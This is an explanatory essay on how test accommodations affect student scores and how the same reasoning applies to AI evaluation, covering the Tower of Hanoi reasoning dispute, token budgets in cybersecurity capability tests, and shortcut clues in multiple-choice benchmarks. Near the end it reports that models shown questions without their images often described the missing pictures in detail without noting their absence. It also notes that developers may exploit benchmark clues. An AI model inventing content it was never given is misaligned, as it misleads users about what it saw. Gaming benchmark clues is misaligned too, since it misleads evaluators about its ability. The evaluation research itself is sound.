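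The table also shows that extra time can give slower students an advantage. On the 40-question test, a slower student with extra time scores 32, the same as an equally knowledgeable student with standard time. On the 50-question test, the slower student scores 36 and the other student still scores 32. A student who works at three-quarters of the usual speed needs a third more time to answer the same number of questions, so 50% more is too much if other students are still short of time. The usual allowance in England, 25%, would exactly suit someone who works at four-fifths of the usual speed. Cuff and colleagues found no empirical basis for preferring 25% to other amounts, but they found one study, by Lewandowski and colleagues, in which 25% let students with learning disabilities attempt as many reading questions as the comparison group had attempted in standard time.

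Real students also differ in what they know, and extra time does little for those who don't know the answers. If the slower students in the example could answer only 40% of the questions they reached, their gain on the 50-question test would fall from 12 marks to 6, below the other students' gain of 8. In an experiment with SAT questions, Mandinach and colleagues found that middle and high attainers benefited from more time but low attainers hardly did. In a mathematics study by Fuchs and colleagues, pupils with learning disabilities gained less than others on calculations and concepts, where they may have lacked the knowledge, but more on problem-solving, where they had more to read and write.

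A *ceiling*, a point above which scores cannot rise, can also produce a boost from which we can learn little about disability. In a 1991 experiment, Runyan gave a reading test with a 20-minute limit to 16 university students with learning disabilities and 15 without. Runyan recorded their scores at 20 minutes and then, without prior warning, let them continue until they finished. Only the students with learning disabilities gained significantly. Zuriff objected that anyone who had finished within 20 minutes could not gain. Some of these students may have hurried because they expected to be stopped, and might have done better if they had known they had longer.

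The effects on individual students also vary a good deal around the average. In one study of extra time that Cuff and colleagues describe, the effects on students with learning disabilities ranged from large losses to large gains. Lovett and Leja found that students with more ADHD symptoms benefited less from extra time, perhaps because their symptoms made it harder to use.

### Ending time limits, and a trial in Brazil

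If many of the problems come from the time limit, examiners could relax it for everyone. *The myth that slow test‐takers are worse students* (Weiner, Park and colleagues, 2026) argues for this in written medical exams. These exams are supposed to measure knowledge and clinical reasoning, so Weiner and colleagues treat any effect of the time limit as construct-irrelevant variance. They would give every candidate the largest accommodation now available, typically double time, so candidates would no longer need a diagnosis, documents or money for an appeal to get it.

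Their evidence includes classroom studies in which slow students scored as well on average as fast ones when everybody had time to finish. They also cite an experiment in which senior hospital trainees all had the same amount of time to diagnose written cases. Those who saw signals suggesting that they were behind schedule made 37% more errors. This is good evidence that feeling rushed harms performance, though it doesn't show how much more time an exam should allow.

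Doctors sometimes have to be quick, so Weiner and colleagues would keep time limits in practical tests of, for example, the response to a cardiac arrest. But they argue that speed on a multiple-choice paper is poor evidence of speed in an emergency, because speed at one task rarely carries over to another. They report one study that points the other way, in which 75 trainees had 30 minutes to deal with 25 simulated emergency patients and the faster trainees were more accurate. Weiner and colleagues consider the setting unrealistic and note that nobody tested how the slower trainees would have done without time pressure.

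Doubling the time closes the gap between the groups only if the test is short enough. In the example above, 80 minutes would let both groups finish the 50-question test and score 40. On the 100-question test, the faster students would score 64 and the slower ones 48, a wider gap than before. Weiner and colleagues therefore suggest shorter questions, three answer options instead of five, and adaptive tests, which need fewer questions because a computer picks each one based on the candidate's earlier answers. These changes would offset some of the cost of longer sittings.

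Cuff and colleagues are more cautious but reach a similar conclusion. They argue that it would be nearly impossible to work out the right amount of time for each student on each exam, so exam boards should make sure that students without extra time can finish, unless speed is part of the construct. Students who received more extra time than they needed would then gain no real advantage from it.

Better experiments could at least establish how much extra time helps. Malcon, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Efficacy of Extended Time on Exams for College Students and Applicants*, describe a trial in Porto Alegre, Brazil, for people preparing for university or in their first year. Each participant takes three 12-question tests of matched difficulty, with time limits of 40, 50 and 60 minutes in random order. By March 2026 the researchers had enrolled 60 people with ADHD and 43 without and had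 begun the analysis, but they gave no date for results. They expect extra time to help everyone, but to help participants with ADHD more.

The trial gives the same people two different amounts of extra time, so it can estimate the gain per added minute in each group. But it may have trouble detecting a difference between the groups' gains, because the researchers chose the sample size to detect gains within individuals, and differences between groups usually take more people to detect. Most participants also come from high-ranking universities or preparatory schools. If they can comfortably answer 12 questions in 40 minutes, then, as with the students who took the 20-question test, the trial will find no benefit for either group, even if extra time helps on tighter exams.

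Experiments of this kind have become less common in research on American schools. *A Summary of the Research on the Effects of Test Accommodations* (Zenisky and Sireci, 2007) covers 32 studies from 2005 and 2006, 14 of which compared scores under different conditions. *A Summary of the Research on the Effects of K–12 Test Accommodations*, from the same publisher, the National Center on Educational Outcomes, covers 13 studies for 2024. Of those 13, six compared scores and eight had fewer than 50 participants. Researchers have turned to how schools choose accommodations and what students and teachers think of them, so much of the evidence on scores is 20 years old or more.

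### Reading aloud

Reading a mathematics test aloud to pupils is unlikely to change the construct it measures, and several experiments have found the expected boost among young pupils. Sireci and colleagues describe one by Tindal and colleagues, in which fourth-graders with disabilities gained 0.76 standard deviations from having a state mathematics test read to them, while other pupils did slightly worse. In another, by Weston, fourth-graders with learning disabilities gained 0.64 standard deviations and other pupils gained 0.31. Weston also found that reading aloud helped more on word problems than on plain calculations and that good readers gained less. These two findings are better evidence than the boost alone because they suggest that the accommodation worked by removing the need to read.

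Among older students the pattern can reverse. One study gave 625 middle and high school students, 388 of them with learning disabilities, two equivalent 30-question mathematics tests, one of which was read aloud. Both groups did better on the test read aloud, but the effect size was 0.44 for students without disabilities and 0.20 for those with learning disabilities. When the researchers pooled their results with earlier ones, they found larger gains for students with learning disabilities in elementary schools and smaller gains in secondary schools. Missing knowledge may explain this, since a fifteen-year-old who has fallen far behind in algebra may understand every word of a question and still not know how to answer it.

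The next table compares these results with two from reading tests. In one, which Sireci and colleagues also describe, Kosciolek and Ysseldyke played a recording of the test to 31 pupils in grades 3 to 5. In the other, a Texas experiment, examiners read only parts of the test aloud.

| Test and pupils | Gain with a disability | Gain of others | Boost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, grade 4 (Tindal and colleagues) | 0.76 | −0.20 | 0.96 |
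| Mathematics, grade 4 (Weston) | 0.64 | 0.31 | 0.33 |
| Mathematics, middle and high school (625 students) | 0.20 | 0.44 | −0.24 |
| Reading, grades 3 to 5 (Kosciolek and Ysseldyke) | 0.56 | 0.10 | 0.46 |
| Reading, grade 3, only parts read aloud (Texas) | 0.91 | 0.15 | 0.76 |

*Effects of accommodations on high-stakes testing for students with reading disabilities* (Fletcher, Francis and colleagues, 2006) reports a Texas experiment that is among the most careful in this literature. Fletcher and colleagues recruited 91 third-graders whose schools had identified them as dyslexic and who did badly on a separate test of reading single words, and matched them with 91 average readers from the same classrooms. Within each group, they randomly assigned pupils to take the state reading test in the standard way or with a package of accommodations. Pupils with the package took the test in two sessions,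 and an examiner read out the proper nouns, questions and answer options, but the pupils had to read the passages themselves.

Among the pupils with dyslexia, 18 of 44 passed with the package (41%) and 4 of 47 passed without it (9%). Average readers did not gain significantly, with pass rates of 77% with the package and 83% without it. This is close to what the strict interaction hypothesis predicts, and time pressure cannot explain it because the test had no time limit. The experiment cannot show which part of the package helped. Fletcher and colleagues doubt that it was the second session, since the pupils already had as long as they wanted.

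*A Meta-Analysis of Research on the Read Aloud Accommodation* (Buzick and Stone, 2014) pooled 19 studies from 1998 to 2013. With the test read aloud, students with disabilities gained an average of 0.56 standard deviations on reading tests and only 0.13 on mathematics tests. The accommodation therefore raised their scores more on reading tests, where it is more likely to change the construct being measured. These figures do not compare their gains with those of students without disabilities.

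### What a boost can and cannot establish

The spelling test with dictionaries showed that a boost is not enough, and reading aloud can produce a large boost for the same reason. Suppose a pupil's mark on a reading test is the share of words they can decode, multiplied by the share of questions they would answer correctly if they knew every word. A pupil with dyslexia decodes 60% of the words and a classmate 95%, and each would answer 80% of the questions correctly if they knew every word, so they score 48 and 76. If somebody reads the passage aloud, both score 80. The pupil with dyslexia gains 32 marks and the classmate 4, a boost of 28.

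That boost is the same whether decoding is an access skill or a target skill, but if decoding is a target skill, a score of 80 is far too high for a pupil who cannot decode 40% of the words. Any group chosen for its weakness in a skill will tend to gain most from a change that makes the skill unnecessary. A boost is therefore evidence that the accommodation matches the students' difficulty, but not that the difficulty is irrelevant to what the test measures.

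Fletcher and colleagues note that in earlier experiments, hearing the passages read aloud helped students with disabilities more than other students. They still conclude that reading passages aloud invalidates a test of reading.

The same caution applies to the Texas result. Fletcher and colleagues argue that because average readers did not benefit, the package left the construct intact. They are probably right, but average readers would have gained little from hearing names and questions even if the test had been meant to measure decoding. The better argument is that the test was designed to measure understanding of passages, pupils read those passages unaided, and no question depended on knowing the proper nouns.

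An accommodation can also leave the construct unchanged without producing a positive boost. In the invented example of extra time, the students' knowledge stayed the same while the boost fell from 8 to −4 because the test got longer. In the study of 625 students, the boost from reading questions aloud was negative, although everyone still had to do all the mathematics. A rule that accepted only accommodations with a positive boost would have rejected reading aloud for those students, even though they had gained from it.

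An accommodation can also change what a test measures without raising scores. McKevitt and Elliott gave 79 eighth-graders a reading test with and without an audio recording, and neither the students with disabilities nor those without scored significantly higher with it. Cawthon and colleagues take this as some reassurance that the recording does not inflate scores. But it may have spared weak readers from decoding the words while making it harder for them to go back over a difficult sentence, so similar scores could reflect different skills.

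Gains can also be too large to believe. Koretz and Hamilton studied accommodated scores on Kentucky's state tests in the 1990s, when common accommodations included scribes, reading aloud and paraphrasing. Sireci and colleagues report that some pupils with intellectual disabilities scored above their classmates without disabilities, which Koretz and Hamilton considered implausible. Under the boost formula, such an effect would count as a great success. To tell whether a scribe or reader supplied part of the answers, researchers need evidence of what the pupil did, such as records of the test session, or of how the pupil later performed without help.

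## Changing the test conditions for an AI system

Evaluators can experiment on an AI model in much the same way. They can reword the *prompt* (the text that gives the model its instructions), add worked examples, relax the answer format, supply tools or raise the computing budget. Unlike a pupil, who may remember the questions when taking a test a second time, a model can answer them under twenty different conditions and start afresh each time. A higher score is still ambiguous, because the change may have removed a barrier or done part of the task. With pupils, a comparison group of students without the disability can help evaluators tell which happened, but they have no such group for an AI model.

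### Why a capable model may fail

In *Anthropocentric Bias in Language Model Evaluation*, the philosophers Millière and Rathkopf (2024) distinguish a system's *performance*, how well its behaviour meets the standard for a task, from its *competence*, its capacity to meet that standard under ideal conditions. They object that AI researchers readily doubt a good score but tend to accept a bad one at face value. They use the term *auxiliary factors* for causes of failure other than a lack of the competence being tested, and they describe three: incidental demands of the task, limits on computation, and interference between processes inside the model.

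Incidental demands call on what psychometricians would class as access skills. A researcher who wants to know whether a model is sensitive to grammar could show it "Every child has studied" and "Every child have studied" and ask which is better, or she could compare the probabilities that the model assigns to the two sentences. Hu and Frank tried both methods in 2024 and found that comparing probabilities often gave better results. Answering the question also requires the skill of judging sentences. A small child may always say "she has" correctly and still be baffled by a question about verbs. But if the claim were that the model can proofread, judging sentences would be a target skill and the direct question would be the better test.

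Computing limits matter most when a model has to answer at once. Millière and Rathkopf compare this to asking a student to solve a problem in her head that she could easily solve on paper. Models often do better if they can write out their working, but then they also have to put it into words. Geiping and colleagues avoided this complication with an experimental model that can process a question for longer without writing anything. One question described somebody who made lamps by putting glow sticks in jars and had to get larger jars because something was too big. The model had to fill in the missing word for what was too big. It favoured "jars" after a few rounds of processing and "glow sticks" after more. Nothing else had changed, so the early mistake came from the computing limit.

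Interference is harder to deal with. Nanda and colleagues trained a network on modular addition, the arithmetic of clock faces, where 9 + 5 = 2. The network memorised answers and also developed a general method, but for a while the memorised answers kept spoiling its results on new sums. More accommodating test conditions would not have fixed this, and the researchers discovered it only by examining the network's internals.

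Auxiliary factors can easily become an excuse for a model's failures, because its defenders can always suggest another one. Such a suggestion is worth taking seriously only if someone can name the factor, change it and predict which questions the model will then get right.

### Giving models and people the same preparation

In 2022 Lakretz and colleagues reported that people did better than language models at making verbs agree with distant subjects, in sentences such as "The keys that the man near the cabinets holds are rusty". Lampinen objected in 2023 that the people had received instructions, training and feedback, while the models had received none. When Lampinen put a few examples in the prompt, the models did as well as people or better, even on sentences more deeply nested than any the people had seen.

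Comparative psychologists aim for *species-fair comparisons*, in which incidental demands affect each species about equally. Fair conditions need not be identical, since a touchscreen that suits a monkey's fingers may not work with a dog's paws. Similarly, giving an AI system a few written examples differs from training with feedback, but both show the test-taker what the task is.

A dispute over whether language models can reason by analogy was harder to settle. Webb and colleagues found in 2023 that language models matched or beat the average person on puzzles such as "If ABC becomes ABE, what does MNO become?" The answer is MNQ, because the last letter moves forward two places. Lewis and Mitchell then shuffled the alphabet. If the new order begins Q, B, M, E, T, K, the same rule changes QBM to QBT and BME to BMK. The models did worse, which Lewis and Mitchell took as evidence that the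 models lacked a general ability to reason by analogy.

Webb and colleagues answered that the shuffled version requires counting places in an unfamiliar order, which the models did badly unless they could run code. Millière and Rathkopf think this could explain the gap, since people can glance back at the printed alphabet. But the models may also have relied on frequent exposure to the ordinary alphabet. A separate counting test would help decide between these explanations. If a model can identify the letter two places after M in the new order but still fails the analogies, difficulty with counting doesn't explain the failure.

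The models in all these studies are now obsolete, so their scores are only of historical interest. The same disagreement about test conditions has continued with newer models.

### The dispute over *The Illusion of Thinking*

In June 2025 researchers at Apple released *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025), which tested *reasoning models* on puzzles of adjustable size. Developers train these models to write out long working before they answer. In the Tower of Hanoi, the solver moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, using a third peg as a stopping place, and may never put a larger disk on a smaller one. A puzzle with n disks takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves. In River Crossing, pairs of actors and agents cross a river in a small boat, and no actor may be with another actor's agent unless their own agent is there too.

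The models did well on small puzzles, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet was nearly perfect with five disks (31 moves). But the models began to fail at seven or eight disks (127 or 255 moves) and soon scored close to zero. Near that point they also wrote less working, although they had plenty of room for more. Giving them the solution method made no real difference. This accommodation should have helped a test-taker who could not find the method, so its failure suggests that the difficulty was in carrying the method out. Shojaee and colleagues suggested that the models might be facing fundamental barriers to general reasoning.

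Lawsen (2025), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, blamed the test for the models' failures. A full answer needs about ten *tokens* (the word fragments in which models read and write) for each move. Tower of Hanoi with 15 disks takes 32,767 moves, or about 330,000 tokens, far more than the output limits of 64,000 and 100,000 tokens that Lawsen used. River Crossing with six or more pairs and a boat for three has no solution, yet the original study counted the models' answers to these puzzles as failures. Lawsen also asked several models for a short program that would print the solution for 15 disks. Nearly all the programs were correct, though Lawsen admitted running too few trials for strong statistics.

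In a revised version, Shojaee and colleagues dropped the impossible crossings and the largest towers, but defended their main finding. Length limits cannot explain a failure with eight disks, where the whole answer takes about 2,550 tokens. Lawsen had suggested that models cut their answers short because they misjudge how much they can write, and quoted an output that broke off with a remark about length. But with eight disks, models typically made their first illegal move at around move 40 of 255, which is an error rather than a shortened answer. Some models also failed River Crossing with only three pairs, which can be solved in 11 crossings.

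Whether asking for a program was a fair change depends on the claim being tested. A correct program can show that a model knows how the puzzle works, although the model may just be recalling a textbook solution. It doesn't show that the model can carry out a long procedure without mistakes, because the computer does that work. Shojaee and colleagues compared it to using software in an exam on integration by hand. The comparison is a good reason to ban programs, but it gives their conclusion little support, because a person who had to write out 1,023 moves would probably make a mistake too, and few people would conclude that the person could not reason.

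Later experiments removed the suspected barriers one by one. In *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025) asked Gemini 2.5 Pro for only a few moves of the Tower of Hanoi at a time. It still began to fail at around eight disks, so answer length was not the whole problem. But on solvable versions of River Crossing, it succeeded with as many as 100 pairs. With a boat that holds four people, two pairs can cross and one pair can bring the boat back, repeatedly. The hardest versions had only four or five pairs and a boat for three, so a puzzle's size is a poor guide to its difficulty.

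A sudden collapse can also come from a small, constant error rate. Suppose a model gets each move right 99% of the time and its mistakes are independent. It will complete 31 moves without a mistake about 73% of the time (0.99³¹), 255 moves about 8% of the time, and 1,023 moves about once in 29,000 attempts, even though its accuracy on each move stays the same.

Raju and Netrapalli (2026), in *A Model of Errors in Transformers*, found that this simple formula fits real results poorly, and developed one in which small errors build up over the length of the text. Their formula has two adjustable numbers, which are roughly a noise rate and the number of plausible wrong answers. They tested it on eight tasks with 200,000 prompts. For the Tower of Hanoi, they supplied an easy rule for every move and labelled the disks at random so that a memorised solution would not help. Accuracy still fell as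 the number of moves grew, and it followed the predicted curve. They concluded that the models were accumulating slips and that their reasoning had not failed. The fit supports this conclusion but doesn't prove it, because another cause might produce a similar curve.

Raju and Netrapalli also improved Gemini 2.5 Flash's multiplication by telling it to treat numbers as polynomials, which labels each digit with its place. With this prompt, Flash did better than the stronger Gemini 2.5 Pro did with an ordinary one. This looks like a true accommodation, since the model still had to do all the multiplication.

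In *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models*, Utsho, Ameen and colleagues (2026) tested six models on nine puzzles and again found sharp collapses, at points that varied by model. GPT-5 Pro solved logic puzzles up to the sixth level of difficulty, while most of the others failed from the third. Utsho and colleagues argue that true reasoning should decline gradually and that sudden collapse points to shallow pattern-matching. But they also use the formula for independent errors, which predicts a steep fall without any change in how the model works. They count any formatting mistake as a failure. Most of the models failed even the easiest Sudoku puzzles, which required them to write the grid as a string of 81 digits, so the format may have contributed to these failures.

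The models therefore did fail at the Tower of Hanoi, but mostly because they made slips in carrying out a long procedure, so their failures are weak evidence about whether they could reason. Newer models have since replaced all of them, so the number of disks at which each one failed no longer matters much.

### The missing reference group

AI evaluators have no standard replacement for the students without disabilities, but the logic of accommodation research suggests three candidates.

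Comparing a model with people may not show whether a change in test conditions solves the task for the test-taker. Suppose an evaluator lets both run code while they solve analogies in a shuffled alphabet. People who can't program would gain nothing, even if running code solves the analogies for anyone who can, while a model that writes good code might gain a great deal. The comparison is more useful for the kind of problem Lampinen found, where one side had better instructions and more practice.

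Evaluators can also make the same change for several models. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, did this with the security firm Irregular. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* reports that newer models gained more than older ones from much larger budgets on cybersecurity tasks. The boost formula would treat the newer models as the group with the disability, which makes little sense. They probably gained more because they were better at using the extra budget, just as stronger students gained more from extra time on SAT questions. The comparison would be more informative about a barrier if the models were otherwise nearly identical, such as two versions of one model, only one of which had practised the answer format.

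The most promising substitute for comparing the two groups of students is to compare one model's results on tasks with and without the suspected barrier. In the invented example below, a model attempts letter analogies in the ordinary alphabet and in a shuffled one, with and without a tool that reports any letter's position in the alphabet being used. The figures are percentages of correct answers.

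| Questions | Without the tool | With the tool | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shuffled alphabet | 40 | 72 | 32 |
| Ordinary alphabet | 80 | 83 | 3 |

The boost is 32 − 3 = 29 points. Each of the four scores comes from 200 separate questions, which gives the boost a margin of error of about 12 points either way, so chance alone is an unlikely explanation. Finding places in the shuffled alphabet seems to have held the model back. Even with the tool, it scores 11 points lower on the shuffled questions, perhaps because of another barrier or because it knows the ordinary alphabet so well.

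This design also has weaknesses. The two sets of questions must be equally hard apart from the barrier. A ceiling on scores can create a false boost, as it did in experiments on extra time. The tool might help merely by making the model work longer, so the evaluator should also try a useless tool, such as one that reports whether a letter is a vowel. As with reading aloud, the boost cannot show whether finding places is a target skill.

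### Drawing out a model's best performance

Developers and governments test models for *dangerous capabilities*, abilities that could enable severe harm, such as helping with a cyberattack. For this purpose, they need to know what a model can do under favourable conditions. *Elicitation* means using prompts, tools, computing budget and training to draw out the model's best performance.

Budget has had a large effect on results in recent cybersecurity tests. AISI built two simulated networks for models to attack, including a corporate network that takes 32 steps to break through, and tested seven models on them with different budgets. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* covers shorter tasks and newer models, including GPT-5.5. The Decoder's *UK's AI Security Institute finds standard benchmarks systematically underestimate what AI agents* summarises AISI's work varying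 the budget on a wider range of tests outside cybersecurity.

| Change in budget | Tasks | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| From 10 million to 50 million tokens | AISI's cybersecurity tasks | Models solved about 8% of the tasks only with the larger budget |
| From 10 million to 100 million tokens | Two simulated networks | Gains of up to 59% |
| Removal of a cap of 2.5 million tokens | The six longest tasks, GPT-5.5 | The model solved the sixth task on every attempt, having already solved the other five every time |
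| Various increases | Seven benchmarks, including software development | Success rates up by as much as 25% |

On AISI's cybersecurity tasks, each doubling of the token budget raised the success rate by about the same number of percentage points. To illustrate the danger of small budgets, AISI imagines a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and 30% with 50 million. The budget doubles about 4.6 times over that range, so each doubling adds a little over 5 points. The first 5-point gain would take an extra 2 million tokens per attempt, and the last would take about 25 million. Still, the average attempt with a limit of 50 million tokens cost only around $10. AISI warns that gains may be smaller in other fields, including some kinds of software engineering.

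If a larger token budget doesn't improve a model's score, the model may have reached its limit, or the test may have stopped it from using the extra tokens. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) notes that caps on turns or time can produce a false plateau. A model with a budget of 50 million tokens and a limit of 30 turns is like a student given an extra hour but no more paper. MLex's *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns* (2026) reports that in July 2026 AISI advised readers to interpret any estimate of a model's cyber risk alongside the budget used to produce it.

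### Best performance and comparability

Examiners usually want comparable scores, so that no applicant has an unfair advantage. Someone testing a model for dangerous capabilities wants to know what a determined user could get it to do. Generous conditions make sense for that test because an attacker won't stop at its time limit.

AISI needs both kinds of score. It caps each cybersecurity task at 2.5 million tokens to follow progress over time, and says that this understates what the models can do. Without the cap, the newest models succeed so often that AISI cannot calculate the length of task at which they start to fail. For its simulated networks, AISI allows up to 100 million tokens and thinks more would probably help.

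Neither a low token cap nor a high one gives a complete ranking of models. Suppose model A solves 40% of a set of tasks with 2 million tokens and 45% with 50 million, while model B solves 30% and 60% with the same budgets. Model A scores higher under the low cap and model B under the high one. Evaluators can publish scores at several budgets instead of choosing one. It's harder to equalise the skill and effort that go into prompts and tools. If a developer spends months on prompts for its own model and an afternoon on a rival's, the gap between their scores partly reflects that difference in effort.

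### When the help does the task

More help does not always give a more accurate measure of the model's ability. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) used GPT-4.1-mini, a fairly small model, in a system that solved the Tower of Hanoi with 20 disks. The puzzle takes 1,048,575 moves, and the system made no mistakes.

Their software requested one move at a time, giving the model the strategy, the current position and the previous move. The model returned the next move and the resulting position. The software discarded replies that were too long or badly formatted, and repeated each request until one answer was three votes ahead. If the model is wrong once in a thousand times and, in the worst case, always makes the same mistake, the wrong answer wins a vote with a probability of about (0.001 ÷ 0.999)³, or one in a billion. A run of about a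 million moves then has about a 0.1% chance of going wrong, whereas it would almost certainly fail without voting.

This is strong evidence that the whole system can carry out a known procedure of a million steps. It is not evidence that the model can plan one, because Meyerson and colleagues supplied the strategy and divided up the work. They say they wanted to study execution separately from insight.

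They also found that small models made about as few mistakes per move as more advanced reasoning models. This suggests that evaluators could more widely check the effect of such help by giving the same help to a much weaker model. If the weaker model scores almost as well, the help is probably supplying most of what the test was supposed to measure.

In tests for dangerous capabilities, the source of the help matters too. Anyone can give a model a larger budget, and AISI notes that the gains on its simulated networks required no particular technical skill from the operator, so it is reasonable to credit those gains to the model. But if a security expert tells the model which part of the network is vulnerable, some of the attack is the expert's work. An evaluator may still want to know how much damage an expert could do with the model's help, but that result describes the expert and the model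 together. To find out what the model adds, the evaluator must also measure how far the expert gets alone.

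## Checking whether correct answers came from shortcuts

Even without help from the evaluator, a model can score too high if something in the test reveals the answers. In *shortcut learning*, training leads a model to rely on a *shortcut*, a route that works on the test but fails on the kind of tasks the test is meant to represent.

An early case comes from *natural language inference*, the task of judging whether one sentence follows from another. Given "A man is playing a guitar outside", a model should accept "A man is making music" and reject "Nobody is outside". In 2018, Gururangan and colleagues and Poliak and colleagues reported that models could exploit clues in the second sentence without seeing the first. For example, if writers often use "nobody" in false sentences, a model can learn to reject any sentence that contains it. *Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next* (Ovcharov,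 2026) treats hiding the question in a multiple-choice test as equivalent to hiding the first sentence here.

### Hiding the question

An evaluator can check for shortcuts by showing a model only the answer options and comparing its score with chance. In *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) trained a small language model to choose the correct answer from the options alone as accurately as it could. They trained it on some questions from each benchmark and tested it on others.

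| Benchmark | Chance | Score from options alone |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU (questions from many academic subjects) | 25% | 39% |
| MMLU-Pro (a later version with ten options) | 10% | 41% |
| SuperGPQA (graduate-level questions) | 10% | 34% |
| TruthfulQA v2 (two options per question) | 50% | 83% |
| MMMU-Pro (questions about images) | about 10% | 51% |

A language model wrote the extra wrong options in MMLU-Pro, and Chandak and colleagues suspect that such options are easier to spot.

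These scores measure a weakness in the test, but they do not show that any particular model exploits it, because a model that can see the question may answer it instead. Without the special training, the same small model got only 23% on MMLU-Pro when shown only the answer options. The blogger shash42 argues in *What does your benchmark actually measure?* that an unused clue still matters, because developers try to raise their scores once a benchmark becomes popular, and using a clue is often the easiest way.

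Some recent models can answer many multiple-choice questions from the options alone, without special training. Ovcharov tested this with 11,990 four-option questions from a Ukrainian exam for judges. He gave Claude Haiku 4.5 only the options, in eight random orders per question. Random guessing would be expected to get all eight right on fewer than one question, but Haiku did so on 1,419. Ovcharov then removed every question that Haiku had got right at least five times, which left 8,128. On these, Haiku scored 20% from the options alone, below the 25% expected by chance, which suggested that the shortcuts were gone, but GPT-5.6, which had played no part in the filtering, still scored 51.5%.

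Some models score above chance only because they favor one answer position. Llama 3.1 8B scored 29.2% on the filtered questions, but it answered A 92% of the time, and A was correct for 29% of them. Ovcharov therefore calculated the score each model would get from its position preferences alone and subtracted it from the actual score. This left Llama with half a percentage point and GPT-5.6 with 26.5. Among 18 models that were not used to filter the questions, four had 8 or more points left and the rest had about 3 at most.

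Rewriting the options did not solve the problem either. When Ovcharov replaced the wrong options with true legal statements borrowed from other questions, Claude Sonnet 4.6's score when shown only the options fell from 39% to 17%. That is so far below chance that a test-taker could gain by avoiding whichever option looks best. The format of the options mattered more. In LEXam, a set of Swiss law exams, the four-option questions have answers such as "i and iii", which refer to statements in the question. With the question hidden, GPT-5.6 and Sonnet 4.6 both scored 23%, close to the 25% expected from guessing.

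### How much of a score the clues could explain

Suppose a model scores 70% on a four-option test of 300 questions, so it gets 210 right. From the options alone it scores 45%, or 135 right. If clues settle a share *e* of the questions and the model guesses the others, then

0.45 = e + 0.25 × (1 − e)

so *e* is about 0.27, or 80 questions. Now assume the worst, that the model owed all 80 of those marks to clues when it sat the full test. It got the other 130 marks on the remaining 220 questions, an accuracy of 59%.

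Some of those 130 will be lucky guesses. The standard *correction for guessing* is

share known = (score − chance) ÷ (1 − chance)

which gives (0.59 − 0.25) ÷ 0.75, or about 45%. The model seems to have known the answers to about 100 of the 220 questions.

So the model knows the answers to at least 100 of the 300 questions. It may also know some or all of the 80 that contain clues, so the true figure could be anywhere from 100 to 180, or up to 60% of the test. In Ovcharov's study, Sonnet 4.6 got 73% of a sample of the removed questions right from the options alone and about 90% with the question visible, so it was using the question too. *BenchMarker* (2026), which describes a set of tools for finding flaws in multiple-choice tests, also reports that models shown the full question score much higher on items they can answer from the options alone. That might be because of the clues, or because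 a model that knows the subject finds those items easy in either form.

The true figure could be below this floor if the options-only check missed some clues. The correction also assumes that a test-taker who doesn't know an answer picks at random from all four options. Someone who can rule out two wrong options will guess right half the time, and the formula will count some of those lucky guesses as knowledge.

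### Clever guessing by people

Students use clues too, a skill psychometricians call *test-wiseness*. Chandak and colleagues report that Frederick J. Kelly, who introduced multiple-choice questions in 1916, later warned that tests built on them turn learning into a search for shortcuts. Exam-writing guidelines advise making the options similar in content so that the right one doesn't stand out.

*Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers* (Balepur, Desai and Rudinger, 2025) describes a science question whose writer ignored this advice. The question asks what would best demonstrate a reaction that gives off heat, and the options are a car engine, a refrigerator, a frying pan and a glass bottle. Gemini 2.5 Pro, shown only the options, chose the engine because the others belong in a kitchen. When Balepur and colleagues replaced the engine with a gas stove, the model wrongly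 chose the glass bottle.

But much of the guessing was more intelligent than that. Balepur and colleagues gave 12 models only the answer options from three benchmarks, and GPT-5 reached 56% on ARC, a set of school science questions. They then read a sample of three models' written reasoning on ARC. The models often recalled relevant facts, discarded false options, or tried to reconstruct the hidden question. When a model tried to reconstruct the question, its version matched the real one 83% of the time if it then chose the right answer, and 9% of the time if it chose a wrong one. Balepur and colleagues compare this to a student who knows part of the material and makes an informed guess. They treat the written reasoning only as soft evidence, because it may not reveal how a model chose its answer.

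The Ukrainian exam raises the same difficulty. One question asks what a child under 14 may do independently. The right answer is "perform minor everyday transactions", and a wrong one replaces "minor" with "various". Nobody could choose between them by looking for the odd one out, but someone who knew the civil code would recognise the right one. That is a fair way to earn the mark if the score is meant to show that the test-taker can recognise correct statements of law, but it is a shortcut if the score is meant to show that they can advise a client, because a lawyer giving advice has no list of answers to choose from. Ovcharov did not test people with the question hidden, so we don't know whether a Ukrainian lawyer would do as well as GPT-5.6 under that condition.

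An evaluator can rule out all help from the options by removing them and asking for a free answer. Chandak and colleagues had a second model compare each free answer with the correct one. On a set of hard mathematics problems, this method agreed almost perfectly with a program that checks answers by rule (0.97 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). Multiple-choice marks for the same problems agreed poorly with the program (0.26), mostly because the tested model had picked the right option but could not produce the answer itself. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, scores fell by over 20% without the options, and the best model tested in 2025 got about 60%.

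Requiring free-form answers also limits which questions can be used. Many questions don't make sense without their options, because only the options show how specific the answer should be. Chandak and colleagues had to discard more than half of the questions, and those they kept were skewed towards science and mathematics.

### Hiding the image

Evaluators can ask questions about a picture without supplying it. *Mirage* (Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues, 2026) tested four leading models this way on six benchmarks, three of them medical. On average, the models kept 70–80% of their usual accuracy. They rarely mentioned that the picture was missing and often described it in detail.

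Those percentages somewhat overstate the problem because they include lucky guesses. A model that scored 36% on a four-option test with the pictures and 27% without them would have kept 75% of its accuracy, even though guessing alone would score about 25%. Comparing the score without images to chance is more informative. On *VMMU* (2025), a set of Vietnamese exam questions, models averaged 51% without the images, against 26% for guessing. *VMMU* reports no sign that the models had seen the questions before, and attributes the result to the kind of elimination and background knowledge that students use.

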